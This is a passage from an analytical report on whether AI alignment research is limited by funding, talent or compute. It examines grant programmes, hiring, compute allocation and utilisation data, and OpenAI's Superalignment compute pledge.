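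If these results apply to alignment, groups may soon report fewer shortages of engineers and more shortages of people who can choose good problems. One participant in the 2025 interviews on automating AI research likewise expected human time to stop being a key constraint. But models may also improve at choosing problems, so a funder shouldn't assume the shortage of people who can do this will last.

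### Whether faster researchers need more compute

When AI makes researchers faster, it isn't obvious whether a funder should then buy more compute or hire more of these faster researchers. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose AI doubles what a researcher achieves in an hour, while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. In the standard economic model with a constant elasticity σ, the value of another researcher-hour relative to another GPU-hour changes by this factor:

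2^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

| Elasticity | Value of a researcher-hour relative to a GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by half |
| 1 | Does not change |
| 2.58 | Rises by about half |

If the elasticity is close to zero, the relative value of a researcher-hour falls almost to nothing, because researchers made faster by AI soon use up the compute. Whitfill and Wu give two estimates for AI firms. If 2.58 is right, AI assistance strengthens the case for hiring, but if the estimate of about zero is right, it strengthens the case for compute. Economists don't yet know which is right, and a researcher can't be expected to know from her own experience.

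A dispute about Anthropic shows how hard it is to separate the two inputs, even with good access. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, including reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

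Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI deserves less than half the credit. His model assumes progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The company then has more ideas to test, so it has a strong incentive to double its research compute too. If it does, progress becomes twice as fast, with 55% of the gain attributed to AI and 45% to the extra compute. If the gain is the 80% that METR credited to AI, AI's own share is 55% of that, or 44%.

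His calculation depends on Anthropic having expanded its research compute in step with its researchers' speed, which is plausible for a company that can buy chips or move them from other uses. An alignment group with a fixed grant can't add compute until its next application. As its researchers get faster, it may therefore start to complain about compute even if its supply hasn't changed.

How long a survey answer needs to stay correct depends on what the funder plans to buy. A group can start using rented GPUs within days, so the funder mainly needs to know what the group lacks now, and an answer about compute can be useful if it is only a few weeks old. A programme that trains research supervisors may take years to produce any, so the funder should base it on what groups are likely to lack by then. Even a recent answer about talent may be out of date before the new supervisors start work.

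## What grant applications and hiring reveal

Grant applications and job advertisements are forms of revealed preference, because applying for a grant takes more effort than answering a survey, and an employer that advertises a job at $500,000 has to be ready to pay it. Funders already have much of this evidence. But hundreds of applications or an unfilled post can have several causes, and the share of applications that succeed is one of the least useful figures, although it is the most quoted.

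### What each step of a grant programme shows

A low acceptance rate does not by itself show that money is short. If 800 groups apply for 40 awards of $250,000 each and the funder makes all 40, it accepts only 5% of applications, even if nearly all of the 760 rejected proposals were poor.

A funder can judge whether it is short of money or of good proposals by comparing the last proposal it funded with the first one it refused. Suppose it received 800 proposals and funded 40. If it would gladly have funded 200, the two proposals are about equally good and another $1 million would pay for four more good projects, so money is short. If it struggled to find 40 worth funding, good proposals are short, and extra money would go to worse projects or go unspent.

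The funder's staff time can also be the limit. In the last row of this table, 200 of the 800 proposals are good, but the staff have time to read only 100, and they find 25 good ones.

| What is short | Proposals read | Good ones found | Awards | Effect of another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 800 | 200 | 40 | Four more good projects |
| Good proposals | 800 | 25 | 25 | None |
| Staff to read them | 100 | 25 | 25 | None until someone reads more |

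Of the last two programmes, one needs better ideas from researchers and the other needs to hire. They look the same from outside because each makes 25 awards and has money left over.

A clear shortage of money doesn't show what groups would buy with more of it. To find out, the funder could look at the budgets in the 160 good proposals it had to refuse. An applicant who has to fit a plan into $250,000 must choose between salaries and GPU-hours, although she may choose what she thinks the funder likes.

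What happens after the award is also informative. Winners who turn the money down probably weren't short of it if they already have other grants, but if they have taken jobs at AI companies, the field may be short of people. A group that has spent only a third of its salary budget after a year has probably had trouble hiring. Returning money at the end is a clear sign that a group couldn't use all of it. Spending everything on time shows much less, because a group can usually find something slightly useful to buy before the deadline.

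### What alignment programmes have found

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, launched in December 2023 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Because OpenAI fixed this split, applications couldn't show whether a student needed the stipend or the research money more.

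Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, described its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research as "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand for funding there was. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organisation made over 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total. The 2024 figure was $46 million, and he credits a call for proposals with part of the increase. He writes that by early 2025 the main bottlenecks were funding and talent, and no longer a lack of useful research approaches. The increase fits a shortage of money, since the team found many more projects it wanted to fund once it invited proposals. But the team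 also changed its approval process to move faster, so some of those projects may have been waiting for staff to review them.

A year later, staff time was clearly a problem. In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving had closed one call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside other work. It was moving staff towards finding founders for new projects because many important gaps had attracted no good applications. Coefficient Giving also warns in its call for AI governance proposals that it may pause submissions if it lacks the staff to evaluate them.

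Britain's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners had helped raise the project's funding to £27 million.

The average award was therefore about £450,000. At that size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the extra £12 million paid for about 27 more that the reviewers were willing to support. If the reviewers kept the same standard throughout, money was the limit at least until the new partners joined.

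Whether funding was still the limit afterwards depends on why 41 finalists got nothing. The announcement does not explain whether their proposals fell short or the money ran out. The roughly 700 rejections at the first stage are weaker evidence for either explanation. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) scheduled only a week between the first deadline and the first results. If UK AISI kept to that schedule, it sorted more than 100 applications a day and may have missed some good ideas that take time to understand.

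In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI gave no reason there. A lack of good proposals would be surprising after 800 applications, but a budget decision, a staff shortage or a change of priorities could each explain it.

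Smaller programmes also report receiving many more proposals than they fund. The AI Safety Fund chose 11 grantees from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its success rate of at most 11% is similar to the Alignment Project's 7.5%. Neither rate shows how good the best unfunded proposal was.

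### How funders' standards create or remove a shortage

Two funders can read the same applications and disagree about whether money or good proposals are scarce. Suppose that 200 of the 800 proposals would produce research worth at least twice their cost, but only 25 would produce research worth at least five times their cost. If each funder has money for 40 awards, one that accepts anything worth twice its cost will say it needs more money, while one that requires five times the cost will say it needs better proposals.

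Funders also change their standards. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes how Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell both lowered theirs in 2026, when they had far more to give. GiveWell had required grants to be at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and now requires six times. Coefficient Giving lowered its threshold from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000. These changes concern global health, where funders can at least estimate lives saved per dollar. Alignment funders have no such unit, so a change in their standards would be harder for outsiders to notice.

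Some funders would rather leave money unspent than fund average work. One funder of corrigibility research (making AI systems that accept correction and shutdown) received over 100 emailed applications, asking for between $1,000 and $300,000, and about 75% did not look promising. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* argues that marginal applicants should usually get nothing, because a few exceptional projects produce most of the value. That approach is reasonable if projects differ that much, but a funder who counts only exceptional projects as good will nearly always find good proposals scarce, however strong the rest are.

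Funders who report a shortage of good proposals could make that claim easier to judge by describing the best proposal they rejected. They could also say how many more they would have funded with twice the budget.

### How calls shape the proposals they attract

Many groups will apply for grants even if a lack of money isn't what limits their work. The Alignment Project's £27 million, divided by 800 applications, comes to about £34,000 per application. A professor who can write one in a few days has good reason to apply, even if her real problem is finding a student. Open Philanthropy made applying even easier. It asked for only 300 words at first, told people to have a low bar for applying, and welcomed those who weren't sure they would accept a grant. That is a good way to discover projects, but it makes the number of applications a poor measure of the need for money.

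Calls for proposals also influence what people propose. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and marked three with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for them. Two of these three were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger. If few proposals for new approaches arrived, the funder could not conclude that researchers had few such ideas, because it had discouraged them from submitting them.

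Open Philanthropy admitted that the list favoured areas its evaluators already knew, which may have helped them judge the proposals. But Berger's conclusion that research approaches were no longer the bottleneck rests partly on applications that his organisation had steered towards particular topics.

Some funders help write the proposals too. The Alignment Project gave shortlisted applicants four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped them improve their plans and budgets. At Coefficient Giving, junior staff on the technical safety team may approach researchers to pitch neglected topics, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. These proposals therefore show what researchers want after talking with the funder. A researcher who would have asked for an engineer may ask for compute because her sponsor suggested it.

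Berger points out that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants began without an application. Staff first had to recruit a founder or build up an organisation, and the resulting projects were far better than the minimum they would fund. Funders can't find such opportunities by reading proposals or surveying existing groups.

A funder could learn more by letting applicants choose between inputs. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call from a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, comes close to this. It offers grants (typically $30,000 to $100,000), office space in San Francisco or Berlin, and compute, and applicants can request any or all of the three. If most alignment groups asked for compute but not money, that would strongly suggest that compute limits their work more than funding does.

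The rules make such a pattern unlikely, though. Asking for one kind of support doesn't limit how much of another a group can request, so a group has little reason to leave anything out. Foresight considers applications for money alone only in exceptional cases, because it wants people who will work in its offices, so a researcher who needs only a salary has a reason to ask for a desk. Foresight also prefers projects that use AI for most of the work to projects with large team budgets, which probably attracts people who want compute.

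The call closed on 31 October 2026, and Foresight expects its review to take about three months, so awards should come around the end of January 2027. Foresight does not say how often applicants to its earlier calls chose each kind of support. Even if it published those figures, they would mostly show which combinations applicants thought would win.

Foresight could solve much of this by giving each successful applicant the same credit, say $60,000, to divide between cash, a desk and GPU-hours at market prices. It could promise applicants that how they divided the credit would not affect who won.

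### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A grant may fail to attract established scientists because it is too small to make changing subject worthwhile. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers, who co-ran the survey about imaginary grants, studied how much money it takes to get scientists to switch. He used records from the NIH, which funds projects that scientists propose themselves and also issues calls for research on topics it chooses.

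Scientists whose past work is closely related to a funding call's topic can apply without changing much, while those whose work is less related have to learn new methods and may have to put their own plans aside. If larger awards attract scientists from the second group, the extra money indicates how much compensation they need to switch topics.

Myers found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of expected award money. This is the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a $1 million grant that one applicant in ten wins is worth $100,000 to the average applicant. To attract people whose work is further from the topic, a funder can raise the awards or fund more of the applicants. Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

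If alignment is similar, a funder that gets few applications from established scientists shouldn't assume they have nothing to offer. The expected £34,000 may have been enough to attract only people whose research needed to change little. Two of the three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate its awards fit this explanation. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying their field's theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing whether an optimisation method that Silverstein had already helped develop makes AI training more predictable. Both projects may well be excellent, but they draw on much of what the researchers already knew.

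Moving into alignment may be easier than moving between areas of medicine. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and animals, while a machine-learning researcher can keep most of her code and use the same GPUs. Open Philanthropy reported that many researchers had already switched to safety and done impactful work.

### Why METR says people limit it

METR is one of the clearest cases of an organisation that says it has enough money but too few people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could already raise the funds it needed and that the supply of talent was the real limit on its growth. Ideally, she would make its then team of 35 many times larger. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

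Her statement deserves more trust than most survey answers because a nonprofit that says it can raise enough money gives donors a reason to support someone else. But she also had something to gain, since an interview about a staff shortage is a good way to attract applicants.

The salary offer is better evidence than the interview of how much METR values researchers. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advert for a research post, offered between $285,548 and $503,116. METR wouldn't offer that much unless it valued a good researcher at about that amount or more. The advert appeared on 10 March and was still online on 12 June, but this is less informative, because an employer that wants to hire several people may keep one advert up indefinitely.

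Whether METR is short of people or money also depends on what it would have to pay new hires. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs, but its president, Chris Painter, notes that it offers no shares. Berger says some people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. Some of them would presumably join a nonprofit that paid enough.

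Suppose, for illustration, that METR pays its 35 staff an average of $350,000 and could attract five more people at $450,000. It would probably have to raise everyone else's pay to match. The new salaries would cost $2.25 million a year and the raises $3.5 million, so each new person would cost $1.15 million a year. METR could truthfully report that it can't find people at its current salaries, even though a donor could solve the problem with $5.75 million a year. The donor would have to decide whether five more researchers were worth that much.

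METR refuses money from leading AI companies and their staff but accepts compute from them. An organisation that gets free compute has less reason to name it as the bottleneck than one that pays for every GPU-hour. METR's needs may also differ from those of groups that develop new alignment methods, because it mainly tests AI systems.

Other testers describe shortages of time, compute and model access as well as people. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some had only days to study a new model before its release, down from weeks. The compute needed for larger tests was also becoming too expensive. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. Hiring more testers won't help much if they have to share the same connection.

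New laws could make skilled people scarcer. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, and reports that too few people have the skills to staff the auditing organisations this would need. This shortage would come mostly from new demand, which a survey of today's vacancies could not measure.

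### What Resolution's conditional money reveals

Almost a third of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution depends on hiring success and compute needs. The full $160 million is slightly more than the funder's total technical safety grants in 2025. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the funder confirmed the grant just six weeks after the first conversation. A funder that offers this much this quickly is probably not short of money for a group it trusts.

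The condition suggests that neither side was certain Resolution could hire enough good people. Resolution plans to pay well above the usual salaries in nonprofits and universities, but will not match the shares that AI companies offer. If it fills its posts quickly, that will be evidence against a general shortage of alignment researchers at that level of pay. If it struggles to fill them for a year, that will be strong evidence of a shortage, because low pay would be an unlikely explanation.

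Even if a group hires quickly, it could be moving the shortage to other alignment groups. A funder should therefore ask how many of the new staff came from outside the field, and how long the other groups took to replace the staff they lost.

The condition will be less informative about compute. Resolution can show that it has hired 20 people, but how much compute they need is partly its own judgement. It wants compute to run AI models that help with theoretical reasoning and to carry out small and medium-sized experiments, and it plans no large training runs. If it spends the extra money on AI reasoning, that could reflect a shortage of researchers as easily as a shortage of compute, since the models would be doing some of the researchers' work.

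### Scarce talent and rejected applicants

Thousands of applicants can't get in, even though some employers can't find enough people. MATS accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, according to Berger, and runs several cohorts a year with around 100 places each. If those rates apply to each cohort, each one gets roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants.

The blogger Scott Alexander complained under Muehlhauser's post that organisations say they desperately need people, then reject thousands of clever people who put great effort into applying. He no longer encourages friends who seem suitable to apply for such jobs. Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, Julian Hazell, had told him that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. That would explain why organisations that need people reject so many applicants, since experienced people could be scarce while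 beginners are plentiful.

Muehlhauser partly disagreed, replying that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university. He named four colleagues who started that way and soon moved a lot of money. However, his team could take only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers. Another commenter said that all four went to Harvard or Oxford, which suggests that even junior posts may be open to fewer people than the adverts imply.

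Coefficient Giving had just extended its deadline because it had received too few applications, and Muehlhauser wrote that it routinely hires fewer people than planned. This doesn't fit a simple surplus of beginners. Good candidates may not realise that grantmaking is open to them, or may have stopped applying after earlier rejections, as Alexander's friends might. The organisation has since looked for beginners through a MATS fellowship for junior grantmakers on the technical safety team.

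Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for experienced people outside the field in *How much technical talent is there?*, a study that Coefficient Giving funded. They identified 403 consulting firms that offered machine-learning services and had about 3.3 million employees in total. Using LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that about 1,100 of these employees had strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80% confidence interval of about 250 to 3,200.

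The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on how rare the team assumed researchers to be. The method for sorting profiles was about 11 times as likely to flag a researcher as a non-researcher, but by the team's own estimate only about one employee in 3,000 was a researcher. Nearly all the flagged profiles would therefore be mistakes if the team simply counted them. The same approach found only nine research staff at Anthropic, which then had about 2,000 employees.

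The practical test is more convincing. The team approached 97 companies, some of them from outside the list of consulting firms. Twenty applied, and eight took part in a three-day trial in which they had to extend existing code with a method for removing knowledge from an AI model. The team recommended three for AI safety work and two more conditionally. So some people outside the field can do this kind of research, and some of them are for hire. Prices ran up to $350 an hour, or $700,000 for a 2,000-hour year.

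Even the highly competent firms wanted someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set goals and direct the research. This supports part of the explanation based on experience, because general machine learning experience appears easier to find than experience in deciding what alignment research to do. It also fits the earlier interviews with experienced professionals who struggled to enter the field.

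*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* attributes the paradox to differences between jobs. It says most people agree that research isn't the most neglected career in AI safety, yet almost all entry programmes train researchers. Founders may be one scarcer role. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for recruiters to find founders, offered $5,000 for successful referrals, and predicted difficulty finding enough qualified recruiters. A rejected research fellow may therefore be competing for the most crowded jobs while other roles go unfilled.

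Rejection rates also exaggerate the number of people left out, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 2,000 people each apply to five fellowships with 100 places each. Each fellowship rejects 95% of its applicants, but if no one takes two places, 500 people, or a quarter of them, get in somewhere. Fellowships also differ in how prepared applicants have to be. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts them by required preparation and type of work, and puts MATS among the most demanding. Many people whom MATS rejects may just need to start with another programme.

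The shortage of supervisors described earlier may also contribute. If each senior researcher can supervise four beginners, ten researchers can take 40, however many people apply. One more supervisor would make room for four more beginners.

Fellowships could check how much of the paradox this explains by recording how many people they would have accepted with unlimited supervisors. If a fellowship with 100 places and 2,000 applicants would have taken 600, many capable beginners are waiting for someone to train them, and a funder should pay for supervision. If it would have taken only 120, more supervisors would help just 20 of the 1,900 rejected applicants.

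## What the use of allocated compute reveals

Some funders give researchers computer time instead of money. Britain's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot both do this, as do some nonprofits and AI companies. A group requests GPU-hours, and records later show how much of its award it used, a figure that is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer.

"Utilisation" can mean the share of awarded hours that a group books, or how much of the chips' capacity it uses during those hours. A group can book every hour it receives and still leave the chips idle for most of that time.

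### From request to award

According to early figures, the NAIRR pilot, which began in 2024, received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. As with grants, the difference doesn't by itself show a shortage.

Applying for compute through the NAIRR Pilot takes little effort. By September 2025, a full-scale request needed a three-page proposal, according to *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). A start-up request needed only a short description, and successful applicants received a capped amount within two weeks. The simple process helps newcomers, but it makes the number of requests a poor measure of need, as with easy grant applications.

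Applicants may also ask for more than they need. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which allocates time on national research computers, scales down requests for GPUs in its annual competition. A group that expects to receive half of what it requests has reason to ask for double, so the gap between requests and awards can make a shortage look worse than it is.

Capacity figures, by contrast, can overstate how much compute is available for AI research. CSET estimated that the NAIRR pilot's machines provided about 3.77 exaFLOPS, equivalent to roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That estimate assumes every chip runs at full speed, and several of the machines also serve scientists doing other work, such as simulation.

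Granted AI, in *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, claims that the number of GPUs never limited the NAIRR. The company thinks researchers at smaller universities lacked an obvious way to get access, someone to ask when a job failed, and confidence that the resource would still exist in 18 months. Data on failed jobs and unused hours would be a good test of this claim.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs a free compute cluster for AI safety research, with more than 150 active users. *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists 80 A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia chip, while the application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists 256. That is between half a GPU and two GPUs per user. The cluster is closed to new outside applicants, which suggests that demand exceeds capacity. But a dedicated team supports the users, so the center could be short of staff as well as chips.

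Other programmes give credits for one company's service. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training AI models, to people doing safety research on models with downloadable weights. Strong demand would show that researchers want to train such models when someone else pays, but not how much compute the whole field needs, because theorists and people studying closed models have little use for these credits.

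### From award to booked hours

Research groups can win computer time and then leave most of it unused. In autumn 2016, the University of Utah's computing centre, CHPC, awarded groups 5.23 million units of time on its general machines. Total use was 3.17 million units, about 39% less than the amount awarded. One group received 132,000 units and used about 25,000. These figures are ten years old and cover all sciences.

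The national ACCESS programme, funded by the US National Science Foundation, is much larger. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) covers its first 16 months, September 2022 to December 2023. About 10% of the roughly 11,500 users consumed about 90% of the credits, so the average user in that top tenth consumed about 81 times as much as the average user in the rest. When usage is grouped by project leader, the top tenth accounts for slightly less than 80%.

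A survey that gives each researcher one vote would mostly record the views of light users, while total demand for compute depends mainly on a few heavy users. However, White and colleagues don't report what share of its award each group used, so some light users may have used up a small award, and some heavy users may have had plenty left.

How much compute researchers use also depends on how much is available. White and colleagues found that GPU use had grown rapidly over the previous three years as more GPUs became available, and that the average GPU job had roughly tripled in size over ten years. They think AI research probably explains much of the growth in GPU jobs written in Python, the main programming language for AI. Researchers may have needed bigger jobs all along, or found uses for the new machines once they arrived.

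Administrative rules also affect the figures. Researchers with smaller ACCESS awards receive half of their credits at the start and the other half after they submit a progress report, according to ACCESS's *Use credits*. A group that never submits the report can use only half of its award, even if it needs the rest.

### A group that uses 40,000 of its 100,000 hours

Suppose a funder awards a group 100,000 GPU-hours for six months, and the group uses 40,000. The funder might conclude that compute doesn't limit this group. That is one possible explanation, but there are at least three others:

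| Why 60,000 hours are left | What the funder would observe | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The group doesn't need them | It has finished its planned experiments and has no others ready | Giving the hours to another group |
| It lacks engineers | Its experiments are ready on paper, but nobody has written the code, or jobs keep failing because of bugs | An engineer |
| It has the wrong hardware | Jobs run out of memory, or the group pays to rent other chips while its free hours sit unused | The same value in suitable chips |
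| The window was too short | Use is still rising when the award expires | An extension |

The monthly record helps separate the first explanation from the last. A group that has run out of useful experiments might use 12,000 hours in the first month, then 14,000, 9,000, 4,000, 1,000 and none. A group that runs out of time might use 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 7,000, 11,000 and 15,000. Both groups use 40,000 hours in total, but the second would use up the rest of its award in four more months at its latest rate.

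Short allocation windows are a problem. The NAIRR Pilot told early applicants that it intended projects to finish within six months. A group that has to hire someone, move its data and adapt its code could easily spend half of that time getting ready. Canadian awards set a target for average use over a period, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling* warns that groups are less likely to reach it if they work in bursts or leave most of their computing until late. Research often follows these patterns because a group has to analyse one experiment before it can design the next.

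A shortage of engineers is harder to recognise, since a group without engineers and a group without ideas can both have weeks when they run no compute jobs. The funder could again ask the group to describe its next experiments. If it can describe them in detail but has nobody to program them, it is probably short of engineers rather than ideas.

Renting other chips is particularly good evidence of a hardware problem, because the group is paying for something it could have had free. It also shows that the group needs compute, which the funder would miss by looking only at the 60,000 unused hours.

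### From booked hours to working chips

Computing centres usually charge for the time a group reserves. The University of Delaware warns users that it will charge them for two hours if they leave an interactive session open that long but run code for only two minutes. ACCESS likewise defines "used" credits as credits charged. These records can therefore show that a group booked all its hours, but not how much of that time the chips spent running code.

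The difference between allocated and used compute can be large. In 2019, Myeongjae Jeon and colleagues published a study of a shared Microsoft cluster where employees trained neural networks. On average, the GPUs were busy for only about 52% of the time that jobs held them.

This measure counts a chip as busy whenever it is running anything, even if it is working below full speed. A stricter measure compares the calculations a chip performs with its theoretical maximum. Meta reported 38% to 43% on the stricter measure when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, even though its engineers had worked hard to make the training efficient. So a funder should not treat 40% on that measure as a sign of waste.

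A group that complains about compute may benefit more from an engineer than from more chip time if inefficient code often leaves its chips idle. Suppose the group in the example keeps its chips busy for half of its 40,000 booked hours. An engineer who raised this to three-quarters would add 10,000 hours of work. Without the engineer, the group would have to book another 20,000 hours to get the same gain, which would cost $60,000 at $3 an hour. At $15,000 a month, the engineer is cheaper if the improvement takes less than four months.

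Leaving chips idle can also be sensible. A researcher who costs $15,000 a month costs about $90 an hour, while her GPU costs $3. If she gives up the GPU each time she stops to think, she may have to wait in a queue to get it back. Keeping it idle for an hour is worthwhile if it saves her more than two minutes. Low activity in such a group suggests that researchers' time is more valuable than compute, and a funder who penalised low activity would slow the research.

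### From working chips to results

The Center for AI Safety credits its cluster with supporting about 100 papers, which other researchers have cited more than 2,500 times. The papers include well-known work on bypassing AI models' safeguards. They are good evidence that able researchers used the cluster, but some of those researchers would have found other GPUs without it.

A paper's importance also doesn't show how much compute it needed. One project on the centre's list removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model on a budget of a few hundred dollars. The research as a whole presumably cost more, but its authors might well have been able to rent the compute themselves. The cluster made the most difference to projects that had no other way to get GPUs, and a count of papers doesn't identify those projects.

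A funder could ask each user at the start what they would do without the award, then check what happened to applicants it narrowly turned down. If most of them published similar work anyway, the cluster mainly saved its users money. If they switched to smaller projects, the cluster allowed research that would not otherwise have happened.

### Why full use proves little

When compute hours are free, a group has reason to run any job that might be useful. It may start with the experiment it cares about most, then repeat it with slightly different settings, and finally run jobs it would never have paid $3 an hour for. A group can therefore use its whole award even if the last hour is worth almost nothing to it.

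Allocation rules can strengthen this tendency. Projects at Argonne LCRC, a computing centre at a US national laboratory, can request more time once they have used over 90% of their initial allocation. The rule sensibly directs extra time to active projects, but it also gives a group that has used 80% and expects to need more next month a reason to find something to run now. AI agents make this easier because they can plan and start jobs overnight without taking up researchers' time.

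Suppose the first GPU-hour is worth $5 to a group's research, and the value of each further hour falls steadily, reaching zero at the 100,000th. If the funder pays $3 an hour and the group uses all 100,000 hours, the award costs $300,000 and is worth $250,000. The first 40,000 hours cost $120,000 and are worth $160,000. The other 60,000 cost $180,000 and are worth only $90,000, which a report of 100% utilisation would not show.

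### Paying groups to return hours

The funder could find out what the last hours are worth by offering to buy them back. If it offers $2 for each unused hour, the group should keep the hours that are worth more than $2 to it and return the rest. For the group just described, different rates would have these results:

| Cash for each returned hour | Hours used | Hours returned | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|
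| Nothing | 100,000 | 0 | $0 |
| $1 | 80,000 | 20,000 | $20,000 |
| $2 | 60,000 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| $3 | 40,000 | 60,000 | $180,000 |

One rate gives the funder one point on the group's demand curve. By offering different rates to groups chosen at random, the funder could estimate how much compute the average group would want at each price. It could also save money by buying back hours for $2 instead of renting them for $3.

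How the group uses the cash is also informative. If it must spend the money on research, its decision is similar to the choice between salaries and GPU-hours described earlier, except that the group has already tried the compute and knows more about how it can use it.

ACCESS already runs a limited exchange. Researchers swap their credits for time on particular machines at set rates, and a GPU-hour takes more credits than an hour on an ordinary processor core, as ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* explains. These choices show which machines researchers prefer, but not whether they would rather have had an assistant, because they can't turn credits into a salary.

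A cash offer has several weaknesses:

- Groups that know about it in advance may request hours just to sell them. The funder could announce the rate only after making its awards, but this works once, so in later rounds it would need to limit how many hours a group can sell.
- Groups may fear that returning hours will shrink their next award. The funder would have to promise otherwise and keep the promise.
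- The rate has to stay below the rental price. At $4, a group could return everything, rent the same chips for $3 and keep the difference.
- A group with the wrong hardware would return its hours at almost any rate, and the funder might wrongly conclude that it didn't need compute. The funder should let groups exchange hours for other chips or a later date before it offers cash.

A group that is desperate for money may also sell compute hours that matter to its research. The sale still shows that the group needs something else even more.

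### OpenAI's 20% pledge

AI companies have far more compute than any academic programme, but their safety teams have to compete with other teams for it. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

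In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to about six people who knew its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. One said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish some research.

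OODA Loop also reported, citing someone from the team, that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. The two reports may share some sources. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company for speaking, so they had more at stake than someone filling in a survey, but they probably also sympathised with the team.

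The pledge was so vague that it was hard to say when OpenAI would have broken it. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to a fixed amount of compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million GPU-hours by July 2023. A fifth of that is 20 million, or five million a year over four years. If the company used 25 million hours in the first year and 200 million in the fourth, it could keep its promise even as the promised share fell from 20% of its annual compute to 2.5%.

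The refusals are good evidence that the team wanted more compute than it had, but much weaker evidence of what the compute would have achieved. The record of a refusal looks the same whether the experiment would have settled an important question or only repeated an earlier result. The refusals also show that managers preferred to use the chips for something else. But because a company earns money from its products, its managers may value safety research less than a philanthropist would.

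A company could learn more by letting its safety team give up unfilled posts in exchange for GPU-hours.

### What AI companies disclose in 2026

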